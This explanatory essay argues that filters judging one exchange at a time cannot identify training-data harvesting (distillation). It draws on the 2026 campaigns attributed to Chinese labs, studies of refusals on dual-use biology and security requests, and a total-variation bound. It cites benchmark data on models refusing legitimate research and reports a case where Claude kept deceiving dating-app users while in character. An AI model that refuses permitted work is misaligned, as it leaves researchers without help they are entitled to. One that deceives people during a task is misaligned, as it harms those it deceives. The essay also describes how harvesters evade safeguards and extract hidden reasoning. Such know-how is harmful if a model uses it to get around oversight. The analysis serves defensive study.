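# Why judging queries one at a time cannot identify training-data harvesting

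## Harvesting, and what a filter sees in a single exchange

Training-data harvesting means collecting an AI model's answers in bulk to train another model on them. The models harvested are mostly large language models that a handful of companies keep on their own servers, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Customers don't get a copy of the model. They send it text through a chat window or an application programming interface (API, the channel that software uses) and receive text back. The terms of use usually forbid customers to build a rival model from the answers, but they already have the answers on their own machines.

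The same companies run filters that block certain answers, especially those that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer system. Many of these filters judge one question and one answer at a time. Using them to catch harvesters as well is difficult because a single question and answer contain so little information.

### From saved answers to a trained student

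Engineers call the technique behind harvesting distillation: they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a query, receives an answer and saves the two as a pair, then repeats this for as many queries as the budget allows. Next comes fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that already works, on a smaller set of chosen examples. For each saved query the student assigns some probability to the answer that the teacher gave, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to raise that probability. If the developer has saved N pairs of a query q and an answer a, and θ stands for the student's parameters, the algorithm looks for the θ that makes

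L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log p_θ(a | q)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all N pairs. The teacher enters this formula only through its answers. Companies have invested heavily in guarding their models' parameters against theft, and distillation goes around those defenses because it needs no access to them, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank. A developer can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts and train on the grades.

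Distillation is an ordinary tool. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller ones, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions. According to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, distillation is authorized when it happens inside one company or under a permissive license for an open-source model. The accepted practice therefore differs from the disputed one in whether one party has the other's permission, and the training runs the same way in both cases.

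The student does not necessarily inherit the teacher's refusals. A provider trains the teacher to decline some requests and also surrounds it with filters, which are separate programs and are not carried in the text of its answers. The trained refusals can reach the student only as examples. If the saved pairs include refusals, the student learns to imitate them, but if the pairs are a million helpful answers about code, nothing in the formula pushes the student to refuse anything. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum makes the stronger claim that distilled models learn little, if any, of their source's safety training. Neither offers a test of its claim, and a student's developer can add safety training of its own. The mechanism supports a more modest conclusion,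 that whoever trains the student decides whether it refuses anything.

### One exchange on its way through a provider's system

Suppose a researcher asks a hosted model a question about vaccine design. The provider receives the text of the question along with an account key, a network address, a time, and a payment record tied to the account. A first check, typically a small classifier (a model that only sorts texts into classes), estimates whether the question belongs to a forbidden class. If the question passes, the main model answers or declines. An output classifier then checks the answer, often together with the question, and blocks it if it falls in a forbidden class. Otherwise, the researcher receives the answer.

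Providers arrange these steps differently and guard some subjects more closely than others. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with mitigations for what the company rates as High capability in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

Call one query together with the answer the model gave to it an exchange. A per-query content judgment is a decision to allow or block that depends only on the text of one exchange. In symbols, it is a rule J that assigns "allow" or "block" to each pair (q, a) and has no other input. The rule can be as sophisticated as one likes, with the provider's best model doing the reading. But if two people send the same question and receive the same answer, J gives both the same verdict. (If the rule involves some chance, it gives both the same probability of a block.)

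The definition of a content judgment excludes some other measures that providers use, such as caps on requests per hour, which ignore what the requests are about, and stricter treatment of week-old accounts. A filter that takes a whole conversation as input is a borderline case, because it has more text to work with but is still limited to one conversation. If a user writes "I am a virologist" in the question itself, J can take that into account but cannot check whether it is true.

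CNAS sorts the signals that can separate unauthorized distillation from legitimate distillation into four groups: prompt, identity, network and behavior. A per-query content judgment uses only one prompt and one answer, which is a fraction of the prompt group. It has no information about who is asking or what else the same person asked, an hour earlier or from another account. A provider might infer who is asking from the email address, payment card, account age or traffic route, but even its full records can mislead, because some harvested exchanges began as a real customer's question that a company relayed or a reseller logged and sold.

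The filter also has no information about what other providers answered. Several cloud companies host the same models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises its customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. As CNAS notes, when a harvester works through several hosts, each host therefore sees only part of the activity.

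The last missing fact is what the recipient does with the answer. They may read it once and forget it, paste it into a thesis, or save it as a training pair. Only saving it as a training pair counts as harvesting, and that happens on the recipient's machine after the final check has run. None of the four groups of signals covers this step directly, so even a provider that has all of them has to infer it.

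### How to score a filter

Four quantities describe how well a filter picks out harvested exchanges. The true positive rate is the share of harvested exchanges that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate exchanges that it flags. The base rate is the share of all exchanges that someone is harvesting, before any filter acts. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that really are harvested, and it follows from the other three. With b for the base rate,

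precision = (true positive rate × b) / (true positive rate × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)).

In an invented example, harvesters account for 1 percent of a million exchanges, or 10,000. A filter with a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent flags 9,000 of the harvested exchanges and 49,500 of the 990,000 legitimate ones. Only about 15 percent of the 58,500 flagged exchanges are harvested, so a provider that blocked them all would turn away more than five legitimate exchanges for each harvested one. If harvesters made up 10 percent of the traffic, two thirds of the exchanges flagged by the same filter would be harvested.

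Anthropic has published counts of harvested exchanges, but its February disclosure gives no total for Claude's traffic, so outsiders cannot calculate the base rate.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had gained access through resellers. Its evidence included a prompt similar to ones it had seen repeatedly. The prompt begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights grounded in real data, with the reasoning set out in full. Any consultant might write such a prompt, and Anthropic acknowledged that it may seem benign on its own. Anthropic said the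 pattern revealed the harvesting, because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow capability.

To attribute the campaigns, Anthropic cited matching network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure, and in some cases reports from other companies that had observed the same actors. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A filter that judges only the content of each query has access to none of this information. Some of DeepSeek's prompts, however, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which a classifier can look for, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that each of the common harvesting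 methods also has benign uses.

By September the counts had grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese companies and gives figures for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July 2026) |
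| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July 2026) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July 2026) |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April 2026) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million. The two columns give an idea of size but don't measure a growth rate, because the periods differ and some of the increase may reflect better detection. CNAS reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated the 16 million exchanges of February alone at 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The research group Epoch AI put the entire fine-tuning set of DeepSeek's R1 model at 6.4 billion tokens.

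On September 8, 2026, the United States government made the same accusation in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

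The advisory's timeline is a reason for caution. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But they date R1 to early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. Later versions of R1 and V3 may explain the mismatch.

### Denials and doubts

These accounts come from the accusers themselves. Anthropic published counts and descriptions but not the logs behind them, and it competes with the firms it accuses. However, Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI also described the same pattern to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Google documented a campaign of over 100,000 prompts without naming anyone.

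The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop its new Kimi K3. Moonshot had not responded by July 23, according to Hamit's *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (2026). But it did deny the accusations, according to a CNN report cited by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*. After the September advisory, none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Business Times' *China 'willing' to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026).

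China's government answered for them on September 9, when the Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, as reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Most of the statement defends distillation itself. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, and that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The fuller text in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* includes the ministry's claim that American firms write unfair geographic restrictions into their user agreements. The ministry answered none of the individual accusations, and it disputed whether the practice is wrong far more than whether it happened.

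There is little independent evidence, and it concerns Kimi K3 more than the campaigns as a whole. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the claims about K3. Hamit notes that some experts doubted Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities because the two launches were so close together. But Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of the answers he analyzed, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Training on Claude's answers would produce that, but so might Claude transcripts on the open web. CNAS, which sides with the accusers, grants that nobody outside the companies can measure how much distillation contributed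 to a given model, because that would mean training the same model twice, with and without the harvested data.

Bulk collection seems to have happened on a large scale, since three American developers report it separately and the Chinese reply mostly defends the technique. How much each company took and what it gained are less certain, but the case against per-query filters does not depend on those details.

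### Commercial copying and dangerous capability

The campaigns mostly show commercial copying. In February Anthropic described the targets as agentic reasoning (working through long tasks with little supervision), tool use and coding. The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun targeted skills such as legal work, creative writing, customer-service dialogue, mathematics and software engineering. Neither list includes biology or cybersecurity. These skills help a company build a better product to sell, so harvesting them is more a problem of competition and trade than of weapons.

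The one clear exception is a campaign aimed at the cyber capabilities of leading American models, which Anthropic reports Zhipu ran before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. Zhipu tried Anthropic's Fable first and gave up after Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the attempt. It then moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees judged to be weaker. Neither of Anthropic's two disclosures describes a harvest aimed at biology.

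Copying a model for profit may still have side effects in sensitive fields. The Frontier Model Forum lists mathematical and scientific reasoning among the common targets. It notes that transferring this reasoning may matter for chemical and biological domains, and that distilled coding skill could raise cyber risk. Anthropic writes that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject. It does not describe the experiments behind this result.

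## Dual-use answers and why the text does not reveal the purpose

Biologists and security engineers need much of the same knowledge as the people they defend against. A dual-use answer serves legitimate research or defense but could also serve an attack. The term comes from the oversight of science. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, defines dual use research as biological research that has a legitimate scientific purpose but may be misused to threaten public health or national security, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012).

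An explanation of a known software flaw is a typical dual-use answer. An administrator needs it to patch the flaw, and an intruder can use it against anyone who hasn't patched yet. Explaining how a virus enters human cells helps vaccine designers, and explaining how a snake toxin works helps people who develop antivenom, but someone who intends harm could learn from either explanation.

Other answers are dangerous no matter who receives them. Working ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files for extortion) or a plan for sabotaging a power grid is of almost no use to a defender. Most answers, such as a corrected spreadsheet formula or a lesson on photosynthesis, have no bearing on harm.

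The boundaries of these classes are less clear than the examples suggest. In describing the cyber safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic writes that all security capabilities are dual use under certain circumstances. It prohibits techniques for evading detection because it says they help attackers far more than defenders, though it acknowledges that defenders use them regularly.

An answer can also change class over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding it that month, and assuming no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the incident as serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so Anthropic would rate the same output as giving an attacker no gain. Classifying an answer therefore requires judging what readers could do with it at a given date, and its wording alone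 is not enough to judge that.

### Purpose belongs to the use

An explanation of a software flaw covers which versions have it and how to fix it, and it reads the same whether the reader plans to install the patch or look for machines without it. The model composes the answer from the query, so the answer can reveal only as much of the purpose as the query does, and the person who writes the query decides how much of it to mention.

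*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "how does this persistence mechanism work?", where persistence means keeping access to a computer after breaking in. A defender cleaning up an infected machine asks this in the same words as someone who wants to write malware.

Suppose a hospital laboratory asks a model what makes a certain strain of bacteria resistant to an antibiotic, so that doctors can choose another drug. An attacker could send the same question to learn how to make bacteria harder to treat, and the filter could only allow both or block both. Medicine has many such cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake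 venom.

A stated purpose is weak evidence of the real one, because anyone can type "I work for a hospital." If a filter allows more when a query includes such a sentence, anyone can get the same treatment by learning to add one. Treating the sentence as a warning sign instead would penalize honest people for explaining themselves.

Campbell and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how mentioning authorization affects refusals. They analyzed 2,390 legitimate requests that students typed during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 21.8 percent of the requests that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the student was on the defending team, and 11.6 percent of the rest. Students may have mentioned it mostly in sensitive requests, which would explain some of the gap.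 The researchers therefore removed the mentions of authorization, and refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Some of that drop may be chance, because they rephrased prompts that models had already refused, and a refused prompt sometimes passes on a second try. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

Other models give free text a lot of weight. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 36 biology prompts to five models under four system prompts, the instructions a developer places at the start of a session. Refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the other three, from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. Any developer can write a different system prompt, so a provider that relies on a sentence of framing lets the requester decide whether the model answers. A claim about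 purpose deserves more weight when somebody has checked it, which has to be done outside the exchange.

Some people state a harmful purpose in the request, for example that they want to get into a former partner's phone. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" even for customers the company has vetted. A filter that reads a single exchange can enforce this rule well, but the rule only stops people who state their intent, and Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

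The rule helps even less against harvesting. A company that wants virology answers as training pairs has no malicious intent to reveal and no need to mention training. The ban on unauthorized training in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies regardless of subject or wording, so a customer can violate it by training a model on an exchange about poetry.

A more careful reader may still miss what a quick filter misses. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 46 fictional research tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. One asks for help producing a protein, and only the sequence file shows that the protein is a toxin. Most models missed most of the hazards. When asked to judge the tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 percent, compared with 13 percent before. The researchers call the estimates preliminary because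 provider filters blocked so many runs that few remained to analyze.

Reading the file more carefully may well improve on this, since the hazard is in it. But finding the hazard would not reveal the sender's purpose. The researchers describe the tasks as simulating "incompetence or abuse", and a careless student and a poisoner could send the same request with the same file.

### What expert readers made of the H5N1 papers

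Human experts have faced the same problem with far more information than a filter has. In fall 2011 the NSABB reviewed two manuscripts on H5N1, a bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, Madison, had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both described mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu studies. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

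In December 2011 the board advised the journals to redact the papers because it was concerned about bioterrorism and accidental release, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The redaction was meant to keep others from repeating the work. *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012), an article in the journal *mBio*, reports that the board heard from experts in influenza and public health and judged that the potential harm of the research outweighed its benefits. The advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held off on publishing.

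In February 2012 a panel convened by the World Health Organization reached the opposite conclusion and supported full publication, as MDedge reported. The NSABB met again at the end of March to review revised manuscripts and reversed itself. In its March 30 findings, NSABB (2012) unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further review and revision. The papers came out in May and June 2012, as CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* notes.

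The reviewers had complete manuscripts. They knew who the authors were, where they worked and who had paid for the research, and they could consult specialists. The bioterrorism concern was about unknown readers, and a provider has the same concern when a stranger asks about a virus.

The reversal by itself is imperfect evidence, because Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised and clarified their manuscripts before the board read them again. But according to NIH, the board also considered information in March that was not in the manuscripts, including unpublished epidemiological data, relevant security information and the views of more influenza experts.

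The split vote is the better evidence. Eighteen experts had the same version of Fouchier's paper and the same briefing at the same meeting, and they still split 12 to 6. They may have disagreed more about how much risk is acceptable than about the facts, but a filter that allows or blocks an answer also has to decide how much risk to accept.

### Where the providers draw the line

In 2026, AI companies mostly handle this problem by sorting requests by topic and making exceptions for people they have checked, rather than by reading requests more closely. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 divide cyber requests into four classes: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems. According to Anthropic, the difference between the legitimate case and the harmful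 one is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Anthropic meant Fable 5's classifiers to block this whole class until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors. The classifiers also blocked a large share of low-risk dual-use requests as a safety margin.

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted customers. The table combines that announcement with Anthropic's usage policy, verification program and August update on biology.

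| Anthropic's rule | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, finding software flaws | Questions about symptoms and lab results, biology lessons |
| Open to vetted users | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Professional research and development in the life sciences |
| Closed to everyone | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion | Designing or producing biological weapons, modifying an agent to adjust its lethality or transmissibility |

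People without vetted access are not always refused outright. When Fable's biology classifier fires, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The system still did this for requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design after the August update.

Even the bottom row depends on context. Read literally, the ban on modifying agents to adjust their transmissibility would cover Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments, which NIH funded and two leading journals published. Anthropic may read the ban more narrowly because it appears under a heading about developing weapons, but that reading depends on the purpose of the work.

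Anthropic requires evidence that an applicant belongs in the middle row, because the text of a request doesn't reveal its purpose. Since October 6, its cyber program has had three levels. Defense Access is open to individuals, who must verify their identity with a passport or similar document. Red Team Access is for organizations that test systems by attacking them, with a default limit of 75 users. A testing firm must show a recognized accreditation or comparable proof, though a smaller firm without one can submit other evidence, such as testers' certifications and a redacted report from a past job. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids. It involves a review with the US government and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic asks applicants to link to sources it can check and warns that "a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough."

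OpenAI makes a similar distinction. The standard version of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that show a flaw is real), according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. It still helps with defensive work such as secure code review, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Before the release, OpenAI said it would allow advanced work first for a group of testers and later for defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

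OpenAI lets vetted organizations use its main models for legitimate biology research if they supply details about themselves and their planned uses, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. It offers GPT-Rosalind, its specialized life sciences product, through a separate route. When OpenAI launched a life sciences model in April, the first customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

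OpenAI also bases part of the decision on the account rather than the text. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Astra can therefore answer a question from one customer and refuse the same question from another, so the decision no longer rests only on the content of each query.

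Vetting establishes who is asking and what kind of work they do, but an approved laboratory can still save the answers it receives and train a model on them.

### Legitimate researchers who get refused

Sorting queries by topic turns away many people with good reasons to ask. Wintermute and colleagues compared their 46 hazardous tasks with 61 routine ones adapted from published research. They ran all of them on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the tasks with hidden hazards.

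The two rates rose and fell together across the 16 combinations, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the surface wording of the request drives both. Words like "pathogen" are common in routine biology, while the hazardous tasks were designed to avoid obvious terms. Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model had done any work. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks and the model declined 4 percent.

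These figures aren't error rates. The researchers say that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that the figures measure how strict a system is, which each developer may reasonably set differently. The researchers also have a stake in the results, since most of them work at two biotechnology companies, American Wetware and LatchBio. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, on using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration".

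Weidener and colleagues found an even wider spread, with refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across 19 models given the same 141 prompts. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and each set poses the same protein-design task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. Of the refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8 percent carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of standard templates rather than case-by-case reasoning. Models that refused more often did not necessarily distinguish the risk levels better. xAI's Grok 4.20 distinguished them best but ranked only seventh in refusal rate. Weidener and colleagues work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence.

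In a separate test, the biosecurity group SecureBio gave 52 models questions that its experts thought a model should always decline and others that it should always answer. Even on the questions to decline, refusal rates ranged from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Many of the models that refused least often were older or smaller.

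Security researchers have similar trouble. In the student competition, models refused 12.2 percent of all requests. The rate was highest for the tasks where defenders most needed help, reaching 43.8 percent for hardening a system against attack and 34.3 percent for analyzing malware. The models refused no requests about log files. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests. Campbell and colleagues also found that a prompt's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than a list of keywords did. The models were therefore doing more than matching words, but they still could not separate defenders from attackers.

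Complaints about current products are harder to quantify. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) calls safeguard interruptions a major criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interruptions were part of why his users wanted to rely less on Claude. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". In the OpenAI user forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, one person who reports doing diabetes research describes blocks on harmless questions, and another complains that small university labs can't get the enterprise accounts that would give them access. Nobody has verified who these posters are.

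Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting to frustrate legitimate users, and then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules. In the company's own tests, the August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic says the improvement will show mostly in everyday health and educational questions, which have little bearing on harm and can be identified by reading the text more closely. Dual-use questions from professional biologists still go to the weaker model, and the company plans to vet the people who ask them.

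Helton, a researcher, had the same experience in cybersecurity. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how Claude's coding tool blocked a request from Helton and displayed a link to the verification program. Helton applied and was approved a few days later for "dual-use cybersecurity activities", based on who Helton was and how Helton used Claude.

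## The argument that harvested and legitimate exchanges look the same

A provider that cannot read a biologist's purpose from a question might still hope to recognize a harvester. Collecting training data is a particular kind of work, and it might leave traces in what people ask or in the answers they want. The case against that hope has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The filter receives only the text of one exchange.
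2. An answer is worth training on for the same qualities that make it worth reading.
3. A harvester is free to ask what legitimate users ask.
4. So the text of an exchange carries little or no evidence of harvesting.

Each premise rules out one way of telling the two groups apart. If the filter also had account records, it could use those instead of the text. If training required a special kind of answer, harvesters would have to ask for it, and their wording would show it. If they could not get ordinary questions, they would have to invent some, which might sound odd.

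### Objections to the premises

A critic can object that the argument defeats a filter nobody relies on, one that judges the content of a single exchange and receives nothing else. Anthropic uses request metadata to find accounts that belong to resale networks, makes some users verify their identity, and bans whole groups of accounts at once. Researchers who design defenses also assume that a provider has more than text. For example, *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of answers to suspected harvesters. It assumes a detector that receives the request's metadata along with the query, and does not address how accurate that detector is.

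The critic is right about what providers do, but the argument is about how much reading the content of exchanges can contribute to their systems. Anthropic's September report includes a case, unrelated to harvesting, where the content revealed very little. A studio in China ran a network of over 20 dating apps on which Claude played many of the people users thought they were meeting, writing about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and according to Anthropic neither the deception nor the money-making was visible from inside any exchange. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning did touch on the harm, but Claude stayed in character.

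A student model imitates the answers it is trained on, so it benefits when they are correct, clear and complete, which is also what a reader wants. The premise about quality rests on this overlap. However, harvesters often want more than a reader does. A reader may be happy with a conclusion, while a developer would like the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its answer. Providers usually hide or summarize that text, so a harvester has to ask for it in some unusual way. In July 2026 OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that used such an extraction pattern, from over 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Requests of this kind do show signs of harvesting, which a filter can look for.

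The premise therefore fails for hidden reasoning but still holds for ordinary answers, which are useful for training even without the reasoning trace. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and used them in its distillation work. A company would be unlikely to buy transcripts if answers written for ordinary readers were useless for training.

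Researchers have also tried to make answers that are good to read but bad to train on. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, examined one such method, antidistillation sampling, which changes the teacher's choice of words so that a student trained on the text performs worse. On a set of school math problems, the method cut the student's accuracy by about 40 percent, but it also cut the teacher's own accuracy by 20 percent, so legitimate readers got less accurate answers too. Libon and colleagues then found that simply cleaning up the saved answers, with no further queries, raised the student's accuracy significantly above the level first reported. They tested small models on one subject, and a better method may exist. So far, though, attempts to separate an answer's value to readers from its value for training suggest that the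 two are closely tied.

A more practical objection is that known harvesters often did not ask what everyone else asks. Anthropic said that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts in the DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns were distinct from normal usage. Libon and colleagues also point out that carefully designed prompts are expensive to produce at scale, so a harvester cannot simply acquire new ones on demand. They therefore give an attacker separate budgets for the number of queries and the number of distinct prompts.

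Volume, however, cannot be seen in a single exchange. Structure and focus can leave a trace in one exchange, such as a stock phrase or a favorite subject, but the trace is often faint. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, write that individual extraction queries often look benign because the known methods draw them from natural sources, including encyclopedia-like text and medical questions. They describe the useful signal as a weak shift across many queries, so their detector processes 1,500 queries at a time.

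The cost of good prompts matters most to a harvester who has to write them. A company with its own customers already receives a steady supply of real questions, and several of the accused companies reportedly used theirs as prompts.

These replies depend on who is harvesting. Libon and colleagues argue that a defense only has meaning relative to a stated attacker, and the same is true of an argument against a defense. A text filter can detect a careless harvester who sends one template a million times, but it might not detect a careful one. To cover both cases, the argument must include a measure of how much harvested text differs from legitimate text.

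### The most that any filter can gain from the text

Let x stand for the full text of one exchange. Write H(x) for the probability that a harvested exchange has exactly this text, and L(x) for the probability that a legitimate one does. A filter is then a rule f that gives each text a probability of being flagged, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Its true positive rate is the sum of f(x)·H(x) over all possible texts, and its false positive rate is the sum of f(x)·L(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

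true positive rate − false positive rate = Σ f(x) · [H(x) − L(x)].

To make this sum as large as possible, a provider would flag every text that is more common among harvesters, where the bracket is positive, and no others. The sum then equals the total excess of H over L. Since the probabilities in each group add up to 1, wherever harvesters send more of some texts they must send less of others by the same total amount. The excess is therefore half of all the differences:

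TV(H, L) = ½ · Σ |H(x) − L(x)|.

Statisticians call this quantity the total variation distance. Because no filter can do better than the best one, it follows that

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(H, L).

The distance is the largest possible difference between how often one group sends texts from a given set and how often the other group does. It is 0 if each text is equally common in both groups and 1 if no text ever comes from both.

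Suppose every exchange is a short question, a long question, or a request for a step-by-step explanation. Legitimate exchanges are split 60, 30 and 10 percent among the three types, and harvested exchanges are split 55, 30 and 15 percent. The distance between the two distributions is 5 percentage points. A filter that flags all requests for step-by-step explanations flags 15 percent of the harvested exchanges and 10 percent of the legitimate ones, and no other rule achieves a wider gap between those two rates.

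The bound applies to every filter that reads only the text. A more capable model may detect differences that a simpler one missed, and so come closer to the bound, but it cannot exceed the bound.

Reading the answer as well as the query does not raise the limit either, because the model generates the answer from the query. The query here means everything the model received, including settings and any earlier messages. If M(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to query q, then harvested exchanges follow H(q)·M(a | q) and legitimate ones follow L(q)·M(a | q). Because M is the same in both, the distance between the two groups' exchanges equals the distance between their queries. An output classifier can assess how dangerous an answer is, but the answer adds no information about harvesting beyond what the query already contains.

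Nobody seems to have published this distance for a real campaign, and testing one filter gives only a lower bound. If a filter catches 5 percent of the harvested exchanges and 4 percent of the legitimate ones, the distance is at least 1 percentage point, but it could be much larger if the filter missed some difference between them. A filter's failure is therefore weak evidence that no filter can work. Showing that the distance is small requires some reason to believe that harvesters send what other people send, which the premises are meant to provide.

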